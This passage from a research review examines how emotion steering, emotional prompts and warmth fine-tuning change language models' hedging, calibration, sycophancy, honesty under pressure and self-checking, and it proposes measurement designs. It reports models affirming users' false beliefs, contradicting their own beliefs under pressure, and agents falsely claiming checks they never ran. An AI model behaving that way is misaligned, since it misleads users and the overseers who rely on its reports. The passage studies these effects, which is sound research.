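Some emotion vectors directly suppress words that express doubt. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated which tokens each vector makes more and less likely. The five tokens that the "loving" vector suppresses most include "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly", and the "inspired" vector also suppresses "presumably".

"Presumably" usually marks the writer's own uncertainty, while "supposedly" and "allegedly" cast doubt on what someone else has said. A model that stops using the last two may be less able to distance itself from a user's claim. It would then fail to object even if its confidence in its own answers were still well calibrated.

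Lost hedges cannot be the whole reason for sycophancy, though. The "happy" and "calm" vectors both raised sycophancy, yet the five tokens they suppress most include swear words, "anger" and "desperate", but no words of doubt. The "loving" reply to the painter even hedges by saying the user "might" be painting with unusual intuition, but it went wrong by leaving out the ordinary explanation. The token lists also show only a vector's direct effect on the next token, not its effect through later layers.

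Readers may lose little information when a model loses its hedges. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), most models hedge with poor calibration without prompting or training to improve it. If a model writes "probably" as often before wrong answers as before right ones, the word doesn't help readers tell which answers are right.

Hedges may affect the model as well as inform the reader. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that adding "possibly" to statements improved the calibration of models' confidence in them more consistently than adding a numerical expression of doubt. A model's earlier words become part of its input, so dropping "possibly" from one sentence could affect how it treats the claim in the next.

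Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, give a stronger reason to take a loss of hedging seriously. They gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not the white one, so the model should express uncertainty when asked whether it is in the blue box. The model was wrongly certain in 14 percent of such cases when it answered in words, 27 percent when it could say "I don't know", and 80 percent when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

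They then found 20 internal features that drive words such as "might" and "could". Suppressing these features on puzzles where the model had correctly expressed uncertainty in words reduced its success from 99 percent to zero. Strengthening them turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know", but changed only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings, because the model almost always gave the highest rating.

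If an emotion vector weakens these features, the model will admit less often that it doesn't know something. An experimenter who relied on ratings from 1 to 5 could miss this. Nobody appears to have checked whether the "loving" or "happy" vectors overlap with these features.

### Lost calibration or lost expression

A model can carry information about its likely mistakes without stating it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied this in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a Qwen model, they found a direction in the activations that tracked how often the model answered a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. The direction that tracked the model's stated confidence was nearly perpendicular to the first, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

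Steering can change a model's stated confidence a great deal without changing its ability. When Miao and Ungar steered Llama-3.1-8B along a confidence direction, its average stated confidence on maths problems rose from 45 to 86 percent, or fell to 18 percent when they steered the other way. In these runs the model was only rating its chances, not solving the problems. An emotion vector that overlaps with this direction would make a model sound more confident without removing its internal signal of error.

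The closest evidence on mood and calibration comes from personality prompts. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), models judged the relevance of documents while playing a personality. High neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and other unpleasant emotions, made every model except DeepSeek-v3 less overconfident. So did low conscientiousness, while high conscientiousness made models assert more confidence and control overconfidence less well. The neuroticism result gives some reason to expect that steering toward positive emotion would raise confidence. But a prompt to be neurotic is also an instruction to sound unsure, and the conscientiousness result shows that a careful persona isn't necessarily well calibrated.

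A direct test would use questions with known answers and compare several signs of confidence:

| Result of steering toward a pleasant emotion | What the model has lost |
|---|---|
| Fewer hedges, but the same confidence ratings and the same willingness to say "I don't know" | Only the wording |
| Higher ratings for right and wrong answers alike, while the internal signal still separates them | The expression of its doubt |
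| Neither the ratings nor the internal signal separates right from wrong answers as well as before | Part of its knowledge of its own mistakes |

Rescaling the ratings helps distinguish the last two cases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of four models was off by 0.16 to 0.27 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. After researchers adjusted the scale using other questions, the error fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. If steering merely inflates all of a model's ratings, rescaling will correct them, but it can't help if the model gives the same rating to its right and wrong answers.

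In the same work, stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline to answer. Declining is therefore a useful test that doesn't depend on hedging words, especially if a wrong answer loses points and declining doesn't.

Reading the internal signal requires some care. Suppose w is the direction that tracks correctness in the unsteered model. Adding an emotion vector v to the activation h changes the reading at that layer to

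w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

With a fixed steering strength, the last term is the same for every question, so a higher reading would be a side effect of adding the steering vector, not a sign that the model had reassessed anything. Researchers should instead check whether the signal in later layers still separates right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers should also steer the model separately while it answers and while it rates its confidence. If steering begins only after the model has answered, any change in the ratings cannot come from different mistakes. If the model is steered only while it answers, the ratings show whether it can recognise the mistakes it made while steered. Asking for the answer and the rating together would make the two effects hard to separate, because Miao and Ungar found that raising stated confidence while a model solved a problem also made its answers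 less accurate.

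## Changing a model's tone by prompt or by training

Adding an emotional sentence to a prompt, whether kind or threatening, barely changes current models' test scores. Training a model to answer warmly has a larger effect. In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, five models trained for warmth made more factual errors than the original models and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Four of the five still scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

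### EmotionPrompt

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one of the first claims that emotional language improves a model's work. Their method, EmotionPrompt, adds sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to ordinary instructions. They tested eleven such sentences on six models and 45 tasks, and reported relative gains of 8 percent on a set of simple tasks and 115 percent on harder ones from a collection called BIG-Bench.

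Both figures use the best-scoring of the eleven sentences, chosen after the results were in. Averaged over all eleven, the gains nearly disappear. With the standard prompts, the score rose from 51.65 to 51.98 on the simple tasks and from 10.16 to 10.61 on the harder ones, where 0 means guessing and 100 means the level of a human expert. GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, did slightly worse on the simple tasks. The 115 percent appears to be the mean of a 17 percent gain with prompts written by people and a 213 percent gain with prompts written by a program, where the models had started from only 2.39 points.

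Several of the sentences also prompt the model to check its answer. One includes a request for a confidence score, another includes the question "Are you sure?", and a third includes a suggestion to take another look. The sentence that worked best on BIG-Bench includes a request for a confidence score and the reasons for the answer. If these sentences help, the request to check may be the reason. Pleasantness is an unlikely cause in any case, because *NegativePrompt* (2024) reported gains of 12.89 and 46.25 percent on the same two kinds of task from ten negative sentences.

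Two details in Li and colleagues' results concern honesty more than skill. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, adding emotional sentences to the prompt raised the share of true answers from a model called Vicuna from 77 to 82 percent on average, but the share of informative answers fell from 32 to 5 percent. A model can give fewer false answers by avoiding definite claims. In the second case, GPT-4 responded to an emotional prompt with words such as "completely" where its answer to the ordinary prompt had "generally", and human raters preferred the ordinary answer. Li and colleagues suggest that sentences such as "You'd better be sure" push the model toward unambiguous language, so part of their effect may be to make the model sound more certain.

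### Larger tests of emotional prompts

One theory predicts that praise lowers a model's accuracy by making it sycophantic, and another predicts that threats lower it by acting like stress. Joshi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Sticks and Stones*, using five leading models from 2026 and four reasoning benchmarks. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and asked the same questions with positive, negative and neutral wording, for 28,000 trials.

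Accuracy with positive and negative wording differed by 0.04 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.34 to +0.42, which makes a difference of more than about half a point unlikely. Accuracy with both kinds of wording was 1.3 to 1.4 points below the 88.9 percent average for neutral prompts, but this gap narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Joshi and colleagues then added irrelevant, unemotional sentences as a comparison, and the results suggest that the emotional wording is just a small distraction.

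This leaves little reason to expect cheerful prompts to improve current models' scores on reasoning tests. It is weaker evidence about the models of 2023, which had much more room to improve, because a model that already gets 88.9 percent right cannot gain 115 percent. But Joshi and colleagues point out that the original gains came from 13 to 20 test items, while their own experiment used 200 to 1,319 per condition.

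An average can also hide a change in reliability. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* (2025) compared neutral, supportive and threatening prompts, and graded the answers on qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity. Neutral prompts generally gave the most reliable answers, while supportive and threatening prompts made quality more variable. The effects differed between models. They also differed between models in *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), which found that politeness sometimes helped a model and sometimes hurt it.

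In other experiments, the prompt expresses the user's own emotion. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" before each question. Across six emotions, three open models and six benchmarks, accuracy mostly stayed close to that with the plain question. Stronger wording made little difference. Rewriting the question itself lowered accuracy more. On school maths problems, a DeepSeek model got 95.0 percent right with the plain question, 95.1 percent with a happy sentence before it, and 93.5 percent with the question paraphrased in a happy tone. Results varied most on questions about people's motives and feelings, but even there no emotion helped consistently.

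Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, and it scored at least as high as the average across fixed emotions on five benchmarks. They take this as a sign that different questions benefit from different emotions. But a network that had only learned the best single emotion for each benchmark would also beat the average, so comparing the network with that emotion would be a better test.

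Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, report something like the full trade-off. They found that GPT-4o mini was slightly more accurate and more sycophantic when prompts expressed joy or encouragement. With human-written encouragement, accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent. But accuracy without any emotional sentence ranged from 89 to 93 percent across comparisons, so the two-point gain could easily be chance, and they ran no significance tests. Their measure of sycophancy is also doubtful, because GPT-4o mini judged which of two replies was more positive. A friendlier reply would therefore count as more sycophantic even if its content was the same.

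The effect of positive emotion may show up in safety rather than accuracy. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to questions for two small models and four fine-tuned versions of them. Happy sentences generally affected accuracy least, but they produced the lowest or joint lowest rate of safe replies to harmful requests in all six models. For the original Llama model, that rate fell by 6.5 percentage points. Steering a Llama model toward joy had a similar effect, though in this study the happy sentences expressed the user's emotion rather than the model's.

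### Why steering could still have an effect

A kind or threatening remark in a prompt mainly gives the model information about the user. It may change how the model represents its own situation only briefly, or not at all. Emotion vectors become less active when the topic changes, so a remark about someone's career may have little influence by the tenth line of algebra. Steering, by contrast, adds the same vector at every token, including those where the model could go back and check its work.

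But prompting is sometimes the stronger method. In Tak and colleagues' gambling task, a prompt that made the model fearful changed its choices more than steering toward fear did. That prompt gave the emotion to the model, whereas most of the prompts above express how the user feels or encourage the model to do well. The null result for kind and threatening wording therefore does not cover every kind of emotional prompt.

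The benchmarks also record only whether the final answer is right. A model could check its work less, or overstate its confidence, without a visible change in accuracy on questions it usually gets right. Zhao and colleagues list calibration and open-ended writing among the things their benchmarks do not cover.

Measuring the activity of the emotion vectors while a model reasons after a kind remark would connect the two kinds of experiment. If the "happy" vector's activity had returned to normal before the reasoning began, the null result would be weak evidence about steering. If the remark kept that vector as active as steering does and the scores still didn't change, that would be evidence against a gain from steering too.

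### Training models to answer warmly

The effects of fine-tuning last through the whole answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation but the same facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: two Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. The fine-tuned models were warmer according to both an automatic measure and human raters.

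The original and warm models answered questions in their own words on four subjects. The warm models made more errors on all of them:

| Test | Subject | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 |

Across tasks and models, warm training made wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more likely. This is a relative increase of about 60 percent, from original error rates of 4 to 35 percent. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than the average for plain questions. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) quotes a warm answer about the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. The answer calls it "fascinating" that coughing can sometimes provide relief. Most models answer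 that the claim is false.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks to the questions. When users said they were sad, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. Expressions of happiness, anger or closeness made no significant difference.

They also added false beliefs to questions, such as following a question about the capital of France with "I think the answer is London". The warm models were about 40 percent more likely than the originals to affirm such a belief. Their error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. The warm models' error rate was already 6.8 points higher on questions with neither a belief nor an emotion, so the false belief accounts for roughly four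 points of the 11-point gap.

### Ruling out other explanations

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, whatever the style of the training data. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same replies rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style, and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was significant in 79 percent of the conditions.

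Cold training is the most important control because it changes the style but keeps the conversations the same. However, concise replies may teach a model to answer the question and stop, which could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to coldness. GPT-4o's cold training also used a lower learning rate because the model became unstable otherwise. The researchers did not train cold versions of the two smallest models.

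Answer length explains little of the effect. The warm models wrote shorter answers (734 characters on average, compared with 877), and longer answers contained somewhat fewer errors. After adjustment for length, warm training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

A loss of safety training is also an unlikely cause, because warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. The researchers also tested three models by asking for warmth in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, instead of training them to be warm. Accuracy still fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when users stated false beliefs.

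The training data may be flawed. The researchers asked GPT-4o to preserve the facts when it rewrote the replies, and they compared a random sample of 50 rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o softened corrections in some of the others while adding warmth, the models would have learned to agree from the content of the replies as well as from their style.

### Flat test scores and less reliable answers

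The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The only exception was the smallest model, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only these two tests on the other four models would have concluded that the change in personality had no drawbacks.

The likely reason is that these tests leave little room for tone. The model picks a letter or works out a number, and a correct answer won't hurt a user's feelings or contradict a theory they believe. When a user asks an open question about a conspiracy theory, the model can correct it, discuss both sides in a friendly way, or agree. The medical results fit this explanation. MMLU also tests factual knowledge, but errors rose only where a user asked about a sick relative and the model replied in its own words. The warm models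 may have retained the knowledge needed for the questions they got wrong. Asking them the same medical questions in multiple-choice form would test this.

Part of the contrast may come from the temperature settings. The researchers used a temperature of 0.8 for the open questions and 0.2 for MMLU and GSM8K, and a higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. A warm model that gives only slightly less probability to correct answers would therefore make more errors on the open questions. Either way, stable benchmark scores do not show that a model is still as reliable after its personality is changed.

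### Does the damage come from warmth?

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that fine-tuning itself does much of the damage. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models with about 8 billion parameters, once on warm replies and once on the original ones. These are the scores in percent for the untrained model, after neutral training and after warm training:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
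|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39 / 25 / 41 | 83 / 84 / 80 | 82 / 55 / 59 |
| TruthfulQA | 74 / 65 / 65 | 82 / 73 / 76 | 73 / 70 / 71 |
| TriviaQA | 66 / 64 / 60 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 49 / 35 / 44 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 50 / 34 / 42 | 31 / 63 / 65 | 68 / 42 / 57 |

Neutral training often did as much damage as warm training, and for DeepSeek it did more, so warmth is not the main problem on these models and tests. Shi and colleagues think the damage occurred because the training conversations were too unlike the test questions.

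That doesn't overturn the *Nature* result. Shi and colleagues respond to the 2025 preprint, and their main text does not discuss the cold training, in which larger models learned from the same conversations without losing accuracy. Small models may be easier to damage, as Llama-8b's MMLU score suggests. In the new experiment, the warm replies were rewritten but the neutral ones are the original ChatGPT answers, so the two sets differ in more than tone. Shi and colleagues also tested TruthfulQA and medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions, the format in which the first study had found little harm. On TriviaQA, where models answered freely, two of the three models did four points worse after warm training than after neutral training.

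The new experiment could hardly have detected an increase in sycophancy either, because the untrained Llama model already chose the user's answer 96 percent of the time on the test of political, philosophical and research opinions.

A second experiment by the same group looks more like the trade-off. They trained the models on 4,803 examples similar to the test questions, again with warm replies. Most scores changed by only a few points, but honesty on MASK fell in all three models, from 50 to 27 percent for Llama, from 31 to 22 for Qwen and from 68 to 55 for DeepSeek. MASK first finds out what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure, so lost knowledge alone would not explain the drop. Honesty was higher in all three models when the training replies were warm only where the subject called for it, and firm or direct elsewhere, than when they were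 uniformly warm.

The MASK results are uncertain, though. Qwen's drop amounts to about eleven of the test's 125 questions. Its score had also doubled after neutral training in the first experiment, which suggests that many things besides warmth affect the score. This second experiment had no neutral version, the control that Shi and colleagues had found missing in the earlier work.

Warm system prompts also gave mixed results. As the prompts became warmer, GPT-4o mini's score on GSM8K fell step by step from 91.5 to 84.6 percent, but its honesty on MASK rose from 12 percent to between 22 and 51 percent. Under the warm prompt from the *Nature* study, Llama's GSM8K score rose from 39 to 65 percent, while its accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 22 percent. These results may not show that warmth raises capability while lowering reliability, because another prompt that demanded even more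 emotional connection left the maths score at 39 percent. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to the *Nature* prompt's detailed instructions, which may have helped a weak model organise its reasoning.

A prompt that put accuracy first and warmth second raised honesty to 66 percent in GPT-4o mini and 85 percent in Llama. Giving people a reason to be careful removed several effects of good mood, and the same approach may work for models. But the experiment lacked a prompt that stressed accuracy without mentioning warmth, so it's unclear whether the instruction counteracts warmth or just makes models more honest whether or not they are warm.

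### Friendliness and good mood

Warmth is a way of treating the user, and a model can be warm without any internal state that resembles happiness. A warm reply to a grieving person, for example, is usually not cheerful. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' text but not their activations, so the "happy" or "calm" vectors may or may not have been more active in the warm models. Steering Claude toward "loving" also made it more sycophantic, which makes a connection between warmth and emotion vectors plausible.

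Ibrahim and colleagues offer social explanations. People tell white lies and soften bad news to protect a relationship, and a model that learns to write like a close friend may learn to do the same. Human raters may also have rewarded earlier models for being pleasant rather than correct. Both explanations fit the larger gap when users were sad, since people tend not to argue with a sad friend. Neither involves the model checking its work less. They fit the plain trivia questions less well, because errors rose there even when the user expressed no feelings or opinion. Something besides politeness may have changed, but the study did not examine how the models reached their answers.

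The study also tested only half of the trade-off, because it found no capability gain. MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed the same or fell, and the researchers did not measure creativity or exploration. A preliminary experiment by Shi and colleagues had similar results. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the replies a judge prefers, to make a Qwen model more empathetic. Its score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5 and its maths score did not change, but its factual recall and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points.

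All five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024, and none reasons at length before answering. The researchers also capped each open answer at 300 tokens, which left little room to reconsider. A current model might notice during its reasoning that the user is wrong, then either decide how to say so kindly or say nothing. Its written reasoning would sometimes show which it did.

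## How to measure the trade-off

Steering can raise a model's score while halving the share of its mistakes that it corrects. If the first drafts improve enough, the final answers get slightly better even though the model checks its work less. An experimenter who records only final answers would then report a gain and miss the drop in self-checking.

### Why accuracy can hide the cost

Suppose a model drafts an answer, sometimes checks the draft, and then commits to it. Let p be the share of drafts that are right and c the chance that the model checks a draft. Let d be the chance that a check repairs a wrong draft, and f the chance that a check spoils a right one. Final accuracy is

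A = p + (1 − p)cd − pcf

The numbers in this table are invented, with d = 0.5 and f = 0.02 throughout:

| | Drafts right (p) | Drafts checked (c) | Wrong drafts repaired (cd) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, unsteered | 70% | 60% | 30% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary tasks, steered | 76% | 30% | 15% | 79.1% |
| Harder tasks, unsteered | 40% | 60% | 30% | 57.5% |
| Harder tasks, steered | 40% | 30% | 15% | 48.8% |

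On 1,000 ordinary tasks, the unsteered model drafts 300 wrong answers and repairs 90, leaving 210. The steered model drafts 240 and repairs 36, leaving 204, so it still comes out slightly ahead. On the harder tasks, its drafts are no better than the unsteered model's, and it scores almost nine points lower.

The same accounting works for any second pass over an answer, as Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows. A check helps on average only if

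d / f > p / (1 − p)

In the invented example d/f is 25, so checking raises accuracy until about 96 percent of drafts are right and lowers it above that. If 97 percent of drafts are right, halving the number of checks raises accuracy from 96.7 to 96.9 percent. On an easy benchmark, steering that only made a model check less often would therefore look like a small gain in capability.

Experimenters have to record each answer before and after a check, because the same change in the total score can come from different numbers of repaired and spoiled answers. In one published experiment, GPT-4's score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. Reitich points out that the model could have repaired none of its 9 wrong answers and spoiled 8 correct ones, or repaired all 9 and spoiled 17.

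Allowing more rounds of checking also hides a drop in self-checking. If d and f stay the same in every round, the model's accuracy approaches d/(d + f), which doesn't depend on c. A model that checks half as often approaches the same limit more slowly. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a limit of this kind for each question. An agent about to delete files has no later rounds, so tests with a single chance to check are more informative about agents.

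The formula makes two simplifications that an experiment should drop. The first is that the model checks right and wrong drafts equally often, whereas a good checker mainly rechecks wrong ones. Suppose that on ordinary tasks the steered model still checked 30 percent of its drafts, including 60 percent of the wrong ones and about 20 percent of the right ones. Its accuracy would be 82.9 percent instead of 79.1. Steering could therefore lower accuracy by making the model check fewer of its wrong drafts, even if the total number of checks stayed the same.

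The formula also assumes that d and f are the same on easy and hard tasks. In the E-STEER experiments, low dominance made the model verify repeatedly, which improved its scores on easier tasks. On harder tasks the model did better with higher dominance, and Sun, Li and colleagues suggest that too much deliberation had introduced errors. If d and f were constant, checking should help most on hard tasks, because they produce more wrong drafts to repair. If this explanation is right, checks on hard tasks repair a smaller share of wrong drafts or spoil a larger share of correct ones, so each level of difficulty needs its own estimates of d and f.

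### Separating the draft from the check

When a model reasons at length, experimenters have to find its draft answer within the text. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used another model to mark every point in the reasoning where a candidate answer appears. Whether the first candidate is right gives p, and later changes of answer show what the checks achieved. Human readers accepted 94 percent of the 426 candidates they examined.

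Across eight reasoning models, more than 90 percent of the passages after a candidate answer left that answer unchanged. Everything after the first candidate added only 1.4 to 3.5 points to accuracy. If steering halved that benefit, accuracy would fall by about 0.7 to 1.8 points, which a small experiment could easily miss. The method also counts any check before the first candidate as part of the draft. Steering may stop a model from verifying each line as it goes, and this would appear as a lower p.

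Unreadable answers can distort all of these figures. If a model runs out of space before answering and then gives an answer on its second attempt, a scoring program counts a repair even though the model never changed its mind. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy into three parts:

ΔA = ΔA_content + ΔA_recovered − ΔA_lost

The content part covers items where the program can read both answers. The other two parts cover right answers that became readable and those that became unreadable. In twelve combinations of model and task with many unreadable answers, readability had a larger effect than content. In five tests of much larger models, the content part was exactly zero, even though the measured gain in one of them reached 27.5 points.

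This matters for emotion steering because positive valence in E-STEER increased readable answers far more than correct ones. One remedy is to let the model finish reasoning, then force it to answer in a fixed format. When Chen and colleagues did this with reasoning that models had already written, it closed a median of 71 percent of the gap between the total change and the part due to content.

### Planted errors

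To test error detection, experimenters can put known mistakes into some solutions, leave others correct, and ask the model whether each is right. Let H be the share of wrong solutions that the model flags and F the share of correct ones that it flags by mistake. Signal detection analysis turns these into a sensitivity S and a threshold T, also called the criterion:

S = z(H) − z(F)

T = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

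The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model with a higher T is slower to object. These invented results show why both numbers matter:

| | Errors flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Sensitivity (S) | Threshold (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Steered, now slower to object | 40% | 4% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
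| Steered, now worse at telling | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |

Both steered models miss 60 percent of the errors. One still recognizes errors as well as before but objects less readily, so asking it to be stricter may be enough to correct it. The other has lost some of its ability to recognize errors, and the happy people in Park and Banaji's experiment appeared to have a similar loss.

Even without steering, a model can endorse most of its own wrong answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B judged its own answers to trivia questions. It endorsed 98 percent of the right answers and 68 percent of the wrong ones, for a sensitivity of 1.67. When the researchers substituted answers that the model had not given, sensitivity rose to 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones, and the model was also more inclined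 to object. An experiment that planted only obvious errors could therefore miss an effect of steering because the task was too easy.

Models treat errors differently depending on whose text contains them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that, on one set of school maths problems, models wrote 179.5 percent more words of correction when an error was in someone else's text than when it was in their own. The test should therefore present planted errors as the model's own earlier words, and also include mistakes the model really made. The steered and unsteered models should judge the same set of errors, because otherwise steering might change which mistakes there are to find.

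Asking the model for a verdict tests whether it can detect an error, but not whether it would check for one unprompted. Another version of the test measures this by letting the model continue from the error without being asked to check. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) cuts the reasoning immediately after an error, then scores whether the next step recognises the error and whether the step after that corrects it. Comparing these scores with the verdicts shows how many errors the model can detect when asked but doesn't flag otherwise.

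A test that scores correction only after the model reports an error can miss errors the model fixes without reporting them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the Claude model that rarely detected its errors still corrected 29 percent of them, while GPT-3.5, which detected most of its own, corrected 27 percent. A model may fix a mistake just by solving the problem again.

The chance d that a check repairs an error is the chance of detecting the error multiplied by the chance of then fixing it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) used this kind of calculation for statements about molecular formulas. Initially, 22 percent of the statements were wrong. The checking system detected 82 percent of the errors, and the model fixed 97 percent of those after receiving the correct value from a reference. These rates predict that 4.5 percent of the statements would remain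 wrong, close to the observed 4 percent. Without the reference value, a model can rarely correct a fact it never learned. A test of steering should therefore use errors that the unsteered model can repair, such as slips in arithmetic, because otherwise it can't show whether steering reduces repairs.

### Rechecks that find something

A model that rechecks its work less often may be no less accurate. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to sort the rechecks in models' maths reasoning into those that found an error and those that only confirmed an earlier result. Between 85 and 95 percent only confirmed an earlier result. When the researchers suppressed rechecks that past cases suggested were unnecessary, the reasoning became up to 20.3 percent shorter without losing accuracy.

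Experimenters should report how many times a model rechecks its work per problem and how many of those rechecks correct an error. Suppose an unsteered model rechecks 20 times per problem and corrects two errors. A steered model that rechecks 10 times and still corrects two is more efficient. If it corrects only one, it may be missing errors that the unsteered model would catch, or its draft may have fewer errors to find. Experimenters should therefore compare the number of corrections with the number of errors in the draft.

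The people who label the rechecks should not know which model was steered and, where possible, should see the text with cheerful or anxious remarks removed. An outside test of whether the revised plan works would be a better measure of whether a check helped than the model's own confidence. E-STEER scored the benefit of replanning by how much the agent's confidence rose from the old plan to the new one, but steering toward pleasantness might raise that confidence without improving the plan.

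### Calibration

Two standard scores measure how well stated confidence matches results. If q_i is the confidence that a model gives answer i, and y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (q_i − y_i)²

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

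ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Lower is better for both scores. Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It gets 8 of 10 right in one group and 4 of 10 in another, and steering changes only the confidence it states:

| Stated confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Right answer rated above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 71% |
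| 100% and 60% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 71% |
| 60% and 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 50% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model that rates every answer 60 percent has a perfect ECE, because 12 of its 20 answers are right, but its ratings no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model that adds 20 points to every rating has the same Brier score as the first, but it still ranks its answers as well as before. An experimenter needs all three measures to tell whether a model has become overconfident or has lost information about which answers are likely to be right.

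ECE and the Brier score can favor different steering strengths. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, steered parts of two small models that inflate stated confidence. On one set of questions, Llama-3.2-3B's ECE improved from 0.570 without steering to 0.063 at a strength of 0.5 and 0.020 at 0.6. Its Brier score was best at 0.5, at 0.146, and worsened to 0.161 at 0.6. The model answered first and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99 in a separate step, so the researchers could steer only the rating.

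Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) sums the squared error over all categories, so its scores range from 0 to 2, while the version above ranges from 0 to 1. The paper also uses 15 bins for ECE. When each bin has few answers, chance alone produces some calibration error, so steered and unsteered models should answer the same number of questions.

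A rating can also reflect how firmly a model has committed to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a test of this based on what the model does next. The researchers steered Gemma 4 31B only after it had answered, while it decided whether to stand by the answer or abstain. They measured abstentions on 200 questions that they had not used to compute the steering vectors. Repeating the test with a "relaxed" vector would show whether that vector makes the model stand by more wrong answers.

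### Honesty under pressure

The MASK benchmark measures honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. In a steering experiment, this comparison separates honesty from knowledge only if the experimenters steer the model the same way for both questions. If they took the neutral answer from the unsteered model, they would count every fact that steering made the model get wrong as a lie. They also need to count evasive replies separately, because a model that declines to answer has not contradicted itself.

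Steering can lower honesty scores even when its purpose is to raise them. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) steered seven models toward honesty in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*. Steering a single layer reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 27.0 to 24.4, while spreading the steering smoothly over many layers raised it to 33.9. A drop of two or three points under a "happy" vector would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of happiness. In two models, they also kept the total strength constant and found that the result depended on how they divided it among the layers. Control vectors should therefore match the emotion vector's strength at each layer, not just in total.

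MASK doesn't cover an agent's false reports of its own checks, but an experimenter can find them in the session logs. The experimenter would list every check the agent claims in its final message, look for the matching command in the log, and report the share of claimed checks that have no match. The share of skipped checks that the agent admits would also be useful to report.

### Pauses before irreversible actions

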